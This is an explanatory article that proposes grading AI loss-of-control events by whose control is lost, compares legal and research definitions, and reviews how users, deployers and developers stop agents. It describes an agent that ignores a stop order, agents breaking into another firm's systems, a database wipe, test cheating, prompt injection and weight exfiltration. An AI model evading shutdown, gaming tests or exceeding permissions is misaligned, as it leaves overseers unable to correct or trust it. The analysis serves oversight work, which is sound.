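# Grading AI loss of control by whose control is lost

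## What does it mean to grade a loss of control by who has lost it?

In AI safety, "loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system they meant to control. The phrase covers very different events, from a chatbot getting around one of its restrictions to a system that nobody can switch off. Anyone who tracks these events needs a way to rank them, and one way is by who has lost control.

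In a hypothetical case, an office manager asks an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps and operates other software) to restock the supply cupboard. The agent has access to the company's purchasing account. By mid-morning it has ordered a year's worth of paper, and the manager messages it to stop. The agent confirms the instruction but keeps ordering.

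If the company's IT administrator can suspend the agent's account, the manager has lost control but the company has not. If the suspension has no effect because the agent is using a login session that the administrator's console can't reach, and only the firm that trained the model can cut the agent off, then the company has lost control too. If the agent has copied itself to machines that no firm, court or state can reach, nobody can stop it. The bill for paper at mid-morning is the same in all three cases, but they differ in who can still stop the ordering.

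### The five tiers

A severity scale sorts events into ordered grades. A higher grade means a worse event, but the scale does not measure how much worse. The five-tier scale has one grade, or tier, for each of five parties, and an event is assigned the tier of the highest party that has lost control.

| Tier | Party that has lost control | In the office case | Who might still stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
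| 1 | User | The office manager | The company's administrator |
| 2 | Deployer | The company | The firm that trained the model |
| 3 | Developer | The firm that trained the model | A government, for instance through orders to data centres or banks |
| 4 | Government | The state with authority over these firms | Other states, or people acting together across borders |
| 5 | Humanity collectively | Everyone | Nobody |

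The user is the person or team that gives an AI system its task. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work and sets its permissions; some documents call it the operator. The developer is the company that trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. A government has legal authority over the other three. "Humanity collectively" means all people, acting together in whatever ways they can.

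The paper supplier in the example is an outside party, meaning a person or organisation that the system affects but that does not use, deploy or develop it. The scale has no tier for outside parties, even when they are the worst affected.

### What a party has when it has control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that writers discuss loss of control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states. It must not be certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Achieving a goal by luck does not count either, so someone who wins the lottery fairly does not control it. They leave the required level of reliability to the context. A stop command that works nineteen times in twenty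 may be reliable enough for an agent that buys paper, but would not be for one that runs the payroll.

Control of an AI system, in this sense, means being able to direct it, limit it, correct it and stop it in time. Chin and colleagues have a broader concern, which is whether people can still get the things they care about, such as a dependable food supply. They argue that people might keep that ability without direct control over AI systems, and might lose it through disruption alone, with no AI gaining control of anything. The difference hardly matters to an office manager, but it matters a good deal for governments and for humanity, whose ability to get what they want could weaken even while every system still has a working off switch.

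Chin and colleagues argue that a party needs a control loop to achieve goals reliably. They take the idea from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. The loop consists of sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat for as long as the goal stands. The office manager senses by reading the order confirmations as they arrive, decides that a year's paper is too much, and intervenes by typing "stop". In the example, the loop breaks at intervention, but it could have broken earlier. If the confirmations had gone to a shared mailbox that nobody opens, sensing would have failed. Decision-making would have failed if the manager had read them and assumed that the agent had found a bulk discount.

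The administrator runs a separate control loop on the same agent, reading a log of its purchases, checking them against a spending policy and suspending the agent if necessary. The developer runs another, using the traffic on its own servers. We can grade an event by party because one party's loop can fail while the others keep working.

An intervention can also go wrong in more ways than by having no effect. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply to AI a method of hazard analysis that engineers developed for safety-critical industries. The method distinguishes four faults in a control action:

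- nobody takes it when it is needed (the manager is at lunch and never types "stop");
- somebody takes it when it is not needed (a nervous administrator suspends an agent that was ordering correctly, and the office runs out of toner);
- it comes at the wrong moment (the suspension takes hold after the supplier has dispatched the lorries);
- it lasts for the wrong length of time (the suspension lapses after an hour and the agent picks up where it left off).

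Barrett and colleagues expect faults of timing and duration to be especially hard to overcome, because an AI system and its human controllers can work at such different speeds. Chin and colleagues describe a related weakness using the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's term "requisite variety", which means having enough capacity to match whatever the environment produces. For example, a manager who can cancel one order a minute has a complete control loop but can't keep up with an agent that places forty orders a minute.

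Oversight, the ability to see what a system does and intervene, is one part of control and can exist without the rest. An administrator who reads every log entry and can suspend the agent, but only after the money has left the account, has oversight without control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, found that published definitions of loss of control differ, with some referring to control and others to oversight.

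### Control is relative

The five-tier scale also rests on a claim by Chin and colleagues that we have to ask who is in control and at what level, because nobody is simply "in control" or "out of control". To illustrate the "who", they describe a delivery driver who decides to steal his load and drives the truck over the state line. The driver is in control throughout, since he has set a goal and is achieving it, but the delivery company is not, since its goal was to get the parcels to their addresses.

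The same split occurs with AI systems when nothing has malfunctioned. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write from the developer's point of view, and point out that a system that faithfully pursues its developer's aims may leave its users with less control, for example by refusing an instruction. Read literally, this would make every refusal a tier 1 event. That seems too broad, and whether a refusal should count depends on how much control the user had to begin with.

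Chin and colleagues use "level" to mean a goal's place in a hierarchy, in which small operational goals serve larger ones. Control over a low-level goal can fail without affecting the goals above it. If one driver skids off the road, a delivery company can send another truck, and its customers may never find out. But if an earthquake stops most of the drivers, the company has lost control of its deliveries. Losing control also doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. For example, a broken thermostat does not by itself freeze the people in the building.

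The five-tier scale records who has lost control but not the "level" of the loss. A user who has lost control of the stationery order and one who has lost control of a patient's medication are both at tier 1. This is a considerable drawback of using a single five-tier scale.

### Why anyone would want such a scale

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from openly available information, reports that the founding literature on AI risk treated loss of control mainly as a threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either under human control or not. The paper treats it as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot bypassing a guardrail technically qualifies. Once events that small count, a yes-or-no classification does little to help people decide which to deal with first.

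Grading by party is attractive because it doesn't require an estimate of damage. Stix and colleagues define severity by how many people an event affects and how badly, but to chart their scenarios they had to use economic impact as a stand-in, on axes they call arbitrary. Damage is hard to estimate while an event is still going on, whereas checking whether the administrator's suspension worked takes a few minutes.

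For the same reason, the scale can be used before any harm occurs. A company could run a drill in which the user, the administrator and the developer each try to halt a test agent, and record who succeeds. It could also ask who would be able to halt a system that exists only as a design. Barrett and colleagues report a view that losing control of an AI system is itself a harm, whatever follows from it. They say the more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Early grading makes sense on either view, since people usually try to manage hazards before an accident happens.

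The grade also suggests whom to contact next. At tier 2, the user and the deployer have tried and failed to control the agent, so the next call goes to the developer. But a tier records only who has lost control, and the developer may not have control either. It may have the means to cut the agent off but nobody on duty at the weekend to do it, or it may be unable to tell this customer's agent from thousands of others.

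### A proposal, and two doubts about it

The five-tier scale is a proposal that no standards body, regulator or AI company appears to use, and no published scale appears to have exactly these five tiers. Others have considered the idea of levels, however. Barrett and colleagues thank Richard Mallah, of the Centre for AI Risk Management and Alignment, for the original research question on "levels of loss of control". They sketch layers of control systems, from direct control of a process that includes an AI, up through management and executives, to regulators and the law, but they leave the upper layers out of their detailed analysis.

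The closest published scheme is from Chin and colleagues, who distinguish three nested scales of who loses control: individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. A user is usually an individual. Deployers, developers and governments are all coordinated groups, so the five-tier scale in effect splits the middle category into three tiers and ranks them. Chin and colleagues give no such ranking, and it is the part of the five-tier scale that most needs defending.

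The ranking looks obvious in the office case because the manager loses control first, then the company, then the developer. This pattern is cumulative, meaning that every party below the highest one affected has also lost control. Not every case follows it. Someone who steals a model's weights and runs the copy at home is both its user and its deployer, and may have full control of it, while the developer can do nothing about it. The event is tier 3 although tiers 1 and 2 are intact, much as the truck was under control when the delivery company had lost control of it. It is far from clear whether that is worse than a tier 1 event in a hospital. Humanity, at the top of the scale, is harder to rank because, as Chin and colleagues describe it, it differs from a coordinated group in kind as well as in size. It has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anybody designed.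 They expect it to lose control largely through an accumulation of small and often sensible delegations, which other writers call gradual disempowerment. Such a loss may not belong on the same scale as a runaway purchasing agent.

The other doubt concerns internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems for its own work, such as research, coding and testing. Here the user, the deployer and the developer are one company, so three of the five tiers may become one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes this setting at two levels, the developer and society, and warns that combining them would make the analysis too diffuse to yield practical requirements. The developer-level losses it lists include the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure and code. It argues that once AI systems can write to the codebase, influence training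 and help with monitoring, the conditions for such a loss can build up gradually, with no single dramatic failure. A developer that loses control this way may never have a moment like the one in the office, when the manager typed "stop" and the orders kept coming, and it has no separate deployer to notice the loss.

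## Whose control do existing definitions and laws have in mind?

Legislators, agencies and researchers have written many definitions of loss of control, and these differ on whose control is lost. Some refer to "humans", some to "anyone", and others to the developer or the operator, so an event can count as loss of control under one definition but not another.

One example shows the differences. The purchasing agent ignores the office manager's instruction to stop and keeps ordering paper, but the company's administrator can suspend it and the firm that trained the model can switch it off. This is tier 1 on the five-tier scale because only the user has lost control.

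### Definitions about "humans"

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a guide that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories have to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

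"Humans" could mean the people dealing with the model or all of humanity. The office event counts under the first reading, because the manager can no longer direct the agent, but not under the second, because the administrator and the developer's staff are human too. It is also unclear whether losing one of the three abilities is enough, as when somebody can still shut a model down but can't direct it. Some parties never had all three abilities, such as the manager, who could direct the agent but not modify the model.

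Stix and colleagues read the Code broadly on both points, and say that loss of control in this sense is arguably already happening. One of their examples is an AI system that cheats to get a high score on a test, so its user can't reliably direct it to do the actual task. In another, a coding system wiped an entire production database even though its instructions explicitly prohibited any changes.

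Other parts of the Code only partly support this reading. It lists difficulty of reversal as a characteristic that may contribute to a systemic risk, not as an essential one, so a loss of control needn't be permanent to qualify. But the essential characteristics include a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale from developers to the businesses that build on their models. A year's worth of paper has no such impact, so the developer would probably have to treat the event as a warning about what the same model could do in thousands of other offices.

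The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm, regardless of who has lost control. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A cybersecurity breach includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. If the purchasing agent only overspends on stationery, probably none of these deadlines applies.

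*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the definition of loss of control from the panel's first brief. The brief concerns an incident in summer 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The definition covers situations in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously.

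"Humans" is as ambiguous here as it is in the Code, but the verbs are clearer. In ordinary English, people who "cannot direct, constrain or stop" an agent can do none of the three. The office event doesn't count as loss of control on that reading, because the administrator and the developer can both stop the agent. The panel seems to allow for degrees, since it adds that the brief doesn't predict "severe" loss of control.

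### Definitions about "anyone"

The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review of the evidence on AI risks, leaves much less room for argument. In its loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems are "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The office event meets neither condition, because the administrator still has control and can switch off the agent with almost no effort.

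The report distinguishes these scenarios, which it calls hypothesised, from present-day cases in which a system's output conflicts with what its developer or user intended. In February 2026, it assessed that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

The 2025 edition worded the second condition differently. Barrett and colleagues quote it as "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether the condition was met if people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 wording usefully clarifies that it is, but the definition still requires everyone to have lost control.

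*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older condition. Its scenarios involve advanced AI that is "outside of human control", with "no clear path to regaining control". "Human control" is vaguer than "anyone's control", but the office event fails the second condition because suspending the agent is an obvious way for the administrator to regain control.

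The two documents differ more over how control is lost. The Singapore Consensus includes scenarios in which people passively cede control to AI systems, as well as those in which the systems actively undermine it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind in its section on loss of control, and discusses over-reliance on AI partly under human autonomy. If humanity lost control through a long series of small delegations, the event would be tier 5 and meet the Singapore definition, but the other report's section on loss of control would not cover it.

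Stix and colleagues quote two more definitions of this kind. In the 2024 Gladstone Action Plan, loss of control means that an AI system "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A statement from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of experts in Shanghai, describes systems outside of anyone's control that pose "catastrophic and existential risks". This second definition includes the scale of the danger as well as whose control is lost.

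### Definitions about developers and operators

Uuk and colleagues say openly whose perspective they take, which is the developer's. For them, developers have lost control once they can no longer "reliably predict or steer" what an AI system does. They start from four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished:

- explicit control, in which the system follows orders literally;
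- implicit control, in which it applies common sense to them (it understands that "restock the cupboard" doesn't mean a year's worth of paper);
- intention-based control, in which it works out what people probably want and does that;
- delegated control, in which it acts without orders, on its own view of what people would approve of.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control. They exclude explicit control because a system that takes orders literally can do unsafe things, and they exclude delegated control because handing over all decisions would amount to losing control.

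The definition is about predicting and steering, so the developer's ability to switch off the agent doesn't settle whether the office event counts. If the developer trained its models to obey a "stop" and this one did not, the developer failed to steer it on this occasion. Whether the developer can still steer its models *reliably* depends on how often the same thing happens with other customers' agents. If the developer instead designed the agent to accept cancellations only from administrators, the agent is behaving as intended and the event doesn't count, even though the manager is just as unable to stop it.

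Stix and colleagues report that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) should identify, respond to and report. The developer's duty to report does not by itself establish whose loss of control must be reported.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is more specific. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". It also covers systems that deviate from rules these people set, change safety constraints without authorisation, exceed their intended scope, pursue different goals, or subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

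"Designers" presumably means the developer. "Operators" could mean the company in the office case or, on a generous reading, the manager who gave the agent its task. Any one item on the list seems to be enough, so the office event probably counts. But the list ends with a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", which could mean that every item requires harm to humanity. The office event would then not count, because surplus paper doesn't harm humanity.

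### The "control incident" in US federal guidance

On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do not act as intended. It defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "policies, controls, or security measures imposed by the operator" to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

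The agencies' full term is "SI control incident", with SI short for "super intelligence". US documents such as this one now use "super intelligence" where most other writers use "AI", and centres at NIST and the NSA use it in their names. The term can mislead because in AI safety "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. An "SI agent" in the agencies' sense typically needs only a generative model and software that lets it use tools, and the agent that buys the paper fits that description.

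The office event probably counts as a control incident. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, accept that the operator's limits may be implicit, and don't require an effect on an external party. It is less certain that the purchases are "significant", or that the manager's "stop" is a limit imposed by the operator. If the company expects its agents to obey the employees who use them, an agent that ignores the manager also breaks the company's rule.

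"Operator" can refer to different tiers. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and added that the practices may also apply to deployers. In a developer's own tests, the operator would normally be the developer, while in the office case it is the company.

A control incident also doesn't require anyone to have lost control in the five-tier scale's sense. Suppose the agent gets around its spending limit and a monitor shuts it down a second later, before any order goes through. This could well be a control incident because the agent compromised one of the operator's controls, even though the company stopped it in time. The agencies have a separate term, "near-miss", for events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming incidents but never did.

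The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that the operator or "any adversarial source" directed. An adversary can direct an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. If a dishonest paper supplier hid an instruction to buy forty more boxes in its online catalogue, and the agent obeyed, the agencies would consider the purchase instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

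It makes no difference to the manager whether an agent goes astray by itself or follows a supplier's hidden instruction. In both cases the manager types "stop" and the agent keeps placing orders, and the five-tier scale puts both at tier 1. Excluding the second case is reasonable if the aim is to study how agents go wrong without outside interference, but the resulting count of control incidents will miss some cases where people lost control of an agent.

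Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the definition to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, although the practices are voluntary. An insurer that copied the wording into a policy might cover paper that the agent ordered on its own initiative but not paper that the supplier tricked it into ordering.

### Which definitions count the office event

The table compares the main definitions. Its last column gives the lowest tier at which an event can qualify.

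| Source | Whose control, in its words | Does the office event count? | Lowest tier that can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | "humans" | Yes, if this means the people involved and one lost ability is enough | 1 or 5, depending on who "humans" are |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | "humans" | Only on the same broad reading, which fits the wording less well | 1 or 5, depending on who "humans" are |
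| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "anyone's control" | No | 5 |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | "human control" | No | 5 |
| Uuk and colleagues | "developers" | Only if it shows that the developer can't reliably steer its models | 3 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as quoted by Stix and colleagues | "human designers or operators" | Probably | None, since disobedience is enough |
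| NIST, NSA and CISA | "the operator" | Probably, unless an adversary directed the agent | None, since breaching a limit is enough |

A definition based on what a named party can no longer do sets a minimum tier. Under Uuk and colleagues' definition, an event counts only if the developer has lost control, no matter how much control the user and the deployer have lost. Under a definition about "anyone", no event below tier 5 counts. The bill and the agencies' practices instead concern broken instructions and limits, so an event can qualify even when every party could have stopped the system in time.

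Even tier 5, the top of the five-tier scale, does not fully match the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At tier 5 nobody can stop the system, but the report's definition also includes systems that people could bring back under control at extreme cost. The scale has no way to record that second case.

### Why incident counts are not comparable

The case of the stolen model shows that the definitions don't form a series in which each broader one includes everything the narrower ones include. We therefore can't treat a count under a narrow definition as a lower limit for a count under a broad one. The developer can no longer steer the thief's copy, so the event fits the wording of Uuk and colleagues' definition, though their study is confined to control that humans lose unintentionally to power-seeking systems. It isn't a control incident under the agencies' definition,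 because the thief is now the operator and the copy is following instructions. The copy isn't outside "anyone's control" either, because the thief controls it.

The runaway purchasing agent can give the opposite result. It probably counts as loss of control under the agencies' definition but may well not under Uuk and colleagues' definition. Each definition includes events that the other leaves out, so no conversion factor could turn a count under one into a count under the other.

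Published counts of loss-of-control incidents depend on the definition used, so two very different figures could both be correct. The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported incidents, found 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to Vishal Mathur in the Hindustan Times. That comes to about 340 incidents. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the count for the same period would very probably be zero.

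Mathur reports the centre's figure without its definition. He explains the term himself as referring to systems that are hard for "operators" to stop, steer or reverse. The same article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening and gives the example of a developer, OpenAI, losing control of part of its own computing infrastructure. Readers can't tell from the article how many of the 340 incidents were developers' losses and how many were closer to the office manager's.

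Comparisons over time are safer if the source and definition stay the same. The centre's previous peak was 10.5 incidents a day in March 2026, and the rise to 11.3 is informative if the centre applied the same criteria in both periods. But the figure covers reported incidents, so part of the rise could come from more reporting.

The problem affects research as well as journalism. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for loss-of-control scenarios and accepted any that could reasonably fit at least one of four definitions: those of the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. They found 40 scenarios. A search using only the International AI Safety Report's definition could not have found more, and would probably have found fewer.

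### Should the definition be narrow or broad?

The main argument for a narrow definition is that it reserves the term for catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for this reason. It accepts that lesser events are concerning, but argues that those with catastrophic or existential stakes call for a different kind of response and greater urgency. (It does not assume that a permanent loss of control must end in extinction, and mentions lasting dystopia and the marginalisation of humanity as other possible outcomes.)

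Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf". If people use "loss of control" for events that fall well short of a disaster, others may conclude that it is not a serious threat. For example, a government office that received eleven loss-of-control alerts a day, mostly about purchasing agents and chatbots, would probably soon stop reading them.

But a narrow definition is hard to apply while an event is under way. People often find out whether regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" only by trying. In the office case, nobody would know at mid-morning whether the agent was a nuisance or the start of something much worse. A register limited to confirmed catastrophes would stay empty until it was too late to be useful.

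A broad definition catches events early, while someone can still correct the system and find out what went wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage high-risk systems partly through incident reporting, though it warns that such practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Aviation uses "loss of control" broadly. Stix and colleagues found that it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path or to a remote pilot who can't command a drone. Neither use depends on whether anyone else could have taken over.

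The narrow definition is better suited to deciding when to declare an emergency, and the broad one to keeping records. The "crying wolf" problem comes mostly from reporting every event under the same label without indicating how much control was lost. An incident register could avoid much of this problem by recording which parties had lost control, which parties could still stop the system, how hard it was to regain control, and whether an adversary was directing the agent. Anyone who preferred another definition could then use the entries to do their own count.

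## What control does each of the five parties have, and when has it lost it?

The office manager, the administrator, the firm that trained the model and a government would each notice and stop a runaway purchasing agent differently, so we need a single test to compare them. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on military AI, offers a good candidate. It holds that the people answerable for a system should be able to prevent, interrupt or contain any serious action beyond its permissions before the mission's deadline has passed. We can apply the same test to any party in other settings by replacing the mission's deadline with the time in which stopping the action would still matter.

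In the office case, a spending limit that the agent can't get around would prevent the order. Suspending the agent's account halfway through would interrupt it, and cancelling the paper before the supplier dispatches the lorries would contain it. Any one of these is enough. Noticing the problem, deciding what to do, intervening and confirming that it worked must all happen before the consequences become irreversible or unacceptable. That deadline might be this afternoon for paper and a few seconds away for a bank transfer.

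Eurasia Review also separates three findings. An agent that exceeded its authority has committed a boundary violation. If people could not contain it in time, operational control failed. If the evidence is missing or unreliable, control is unverified. Only the failure to contain the agent in time is a loss on the five-tier scale. The article recommends cutting a system's permissions while control over it is unverified, which is sensible during an event, but someone grading the event afterwards can only record that party's control as unknown.

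A party can also have a lapse, in which it fails the test briefly and then recovers. Suppose the administrator's console freezes for ten minutes, but the suspension still goes through before the lorries leave. A lapse becomes a loss if time runs out before control returns, or if the administrator has no way to regain it. A delay of a few minutes is tolerable for an agent handling stationery, but the same delay could be a loss for an agent that moves money.

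The length of a lapse also depends on when we start counting. The UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation on 28 July 2026, and Eurasia Review reports that it ended the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That is the institute's response time, and to measure the whole lapse we would also need to know how long the agents had been out of bounds before anyone noticed.

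The table gives the means that each party usually has. The speeds are rough and assume that somebody is on duty.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent's messages and results | Give instructions, press a stop button | Seconds, if watching |
| Deployer | Logs of the systems that the agent uses | Set permissions, revoke credentials, suspend the agent | Minutes |
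| Developer | Traffic on its own servers, test results | Cut off a customer, withdraw the model, retrain it | Minutes to cut off, weeks or more to retrain |
| Government | What companies report and inspectors find | Pass laws, issue orders, inspect, use emergency powers | Hours or days for an order, often years for a law |
| Humanity collectively | What scientists, journalists and institutions find out and share | Agree on treaties and bans, and carry them out | Usually years |

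### The user

How much control a user has depends on how the agent's designers built it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator makes the plans, and the agent acts only when called on. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant may be unable to take over but can pause the agent or ask it for changes. The essay treats the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a user can still be in charge of a very capable agent.

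The office manager's role is roughly that of a consultant. A manager who types "stop" is asking the agent to stop itself, which works only if the agent cooperates. A button that ends the agent's session from outside works even if it doesn't. A manager who can only send messages has much weaker control than one with a button, though both may miss the difference until something goes wrong.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them, so they may not know what instructions the company running the application has given the model.

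*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* counts an AI agent as a user when it asks another agent for help. If the office agent asks a second agent to compare paper prices, the manager is still the user of both under the five-tier scale, because the scale grades people's control. The manager's "stop" must therefore reach the second agent too.

A user has lost control if they try the strongest means they have of stopping the agent and it still takes another consequential action that they can't undo in time. The evidence should come from outside the agent. In the office case, the agent confirmed the instruction but kept ordering, so the supplier's order book is better evidence than the agent's reply.

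### Why disobedience is not always a loss

An agent that refuses its user may be doing what somebody with more authority intended. Some developers publish the order of authority that they train their models to follow. OpenAI revised its version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, "developers" direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

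In OpenAI's Model Spec, a "developer" is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models. On the five-tier scale, that customer is usually the deployer, and OpenAI is the developer.

The 2025 version has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

- root, for fixed rules in the Spec that no message can override;
- system, for rules that OpenAI sets but can vary, for example by the user's age;
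- developer, for instructions from the customer who built the application;
- user, for instructions from the person using it;
- guideline, for defaults that the context alone can override.

Text that the model finds on a web page or receives from a tool has no authority unless a party higher in the order of authority grants it some. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the order fundamentally unchanged.

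Under these rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so the manager's "stop" replaces the manager's "restock the cupboard", and the agent should stop. But if the company has told the agent to take cancellations only from the administrator, the company's instruction outranks the manager's, and the agent is right to carry on. In that case the manager hasn't lost the power to cancel, because the company never gave it to them.

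The same is true of refusals that no customer can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb. The refusal frustrates the user, but the developer's control is working as intended.

An agent may also be right to stop when its user would prefer it to continue. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which the model has a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. It must not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop in some cases involving the supplier's bank details.

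The October version also strengthens the case for counting some disobedience as a fault. According to thezvi, the model should now actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and it should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work. An agent that confirmed a valid "stop" and then passed its remaining orders to a second agent would break both rules. But OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly waive it and give up some control before the task begins.

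Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also places the company above operators, and operators above users, though the order is not strict. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. If a model relies more on judgment, it is probably harder to look up whether its developer intended a particular refusal.

A published order of authority also only describes how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. So when an agent disobeys a user, a grader should first look for a valid instruction from someone entitled to overrule that user. If there is one, the user has lost no control. Otherwise the agent is at fault, but the user has lost control only if they can't stop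 it by other means in time.

None of OpenAI's five levels belongs to a government or to humanity. OpenAI's red-line principles, which did not change in October, include a commitment to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. But no level carries messages from a parliament or a court, so parliaments and courts have to act through the companies that write the rules or through whoever owns the machines.

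### The deployer

A deployer exercises much of its control before the agent starts. CISA, the NSA and NIST published practices in October that recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires. They also recommend limiting its network connections to an approved list and routing them through a monitored gateway, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. So a deployer should not count a spending limit as control until someone has tested whether an agent can get past it.

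Once the agent is running, the deployer depends on credentials and logs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga argues that each agent should have its own short-lived credential that the company can revoke. He adds that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, but the company has the logs of the systems in which the agent acted. His firm works in this field, so he has an interest in the advice. But his point about the logs is sound, because an agent can misreport its own actions much more easily than it can alter a log it has no access to.

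Suspending an agent can fail because it acts in many places at once. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent with access to several tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that they also warned that agents may fail faster than people can react. The deployer then controls fast-moving agents mostly through limits it set in advance.

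The deployer can test whether it still has control by revoking all the agent's credentials, then checking the logs of every system the agent could reach. If new actions appear after the revocation and the deployer can't reverse them in time, it has lost control. In the office case, the purchases made through the forgotten login session would appear in the supplier's records even though the administrator's console listed the agent as suspended.

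Deciding when a lapse is over takes more care. The agencies advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting an agent. If a company restarts its agent because the orders have stopped, but has not found the forgotten login session, it has not regained control.

A deployer may also have every credential and still be unable to use them because it can't manage without the system. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant reportedly handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna cut back on hiring staff for the same work, but service deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and it had to start hiring again. It could have switched the assistant off in minutes, but replacing the people took much longer. For this reason, Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise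 running essential functions without the AI.

### The developer

The developer can do more than any deployer, at least while the model runs only on servers the developer controls. It can cut off one customer's agent or stop serving the model altogether. It can also retrain the model so that the fault doesn't recur, but retraining is too slow to help with an event already under way. Withdrawing the model is fast, but it would stop every other customer's work along with the runaway purchasing agent, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to do it if the agent has only ordered a few pallets of paper.

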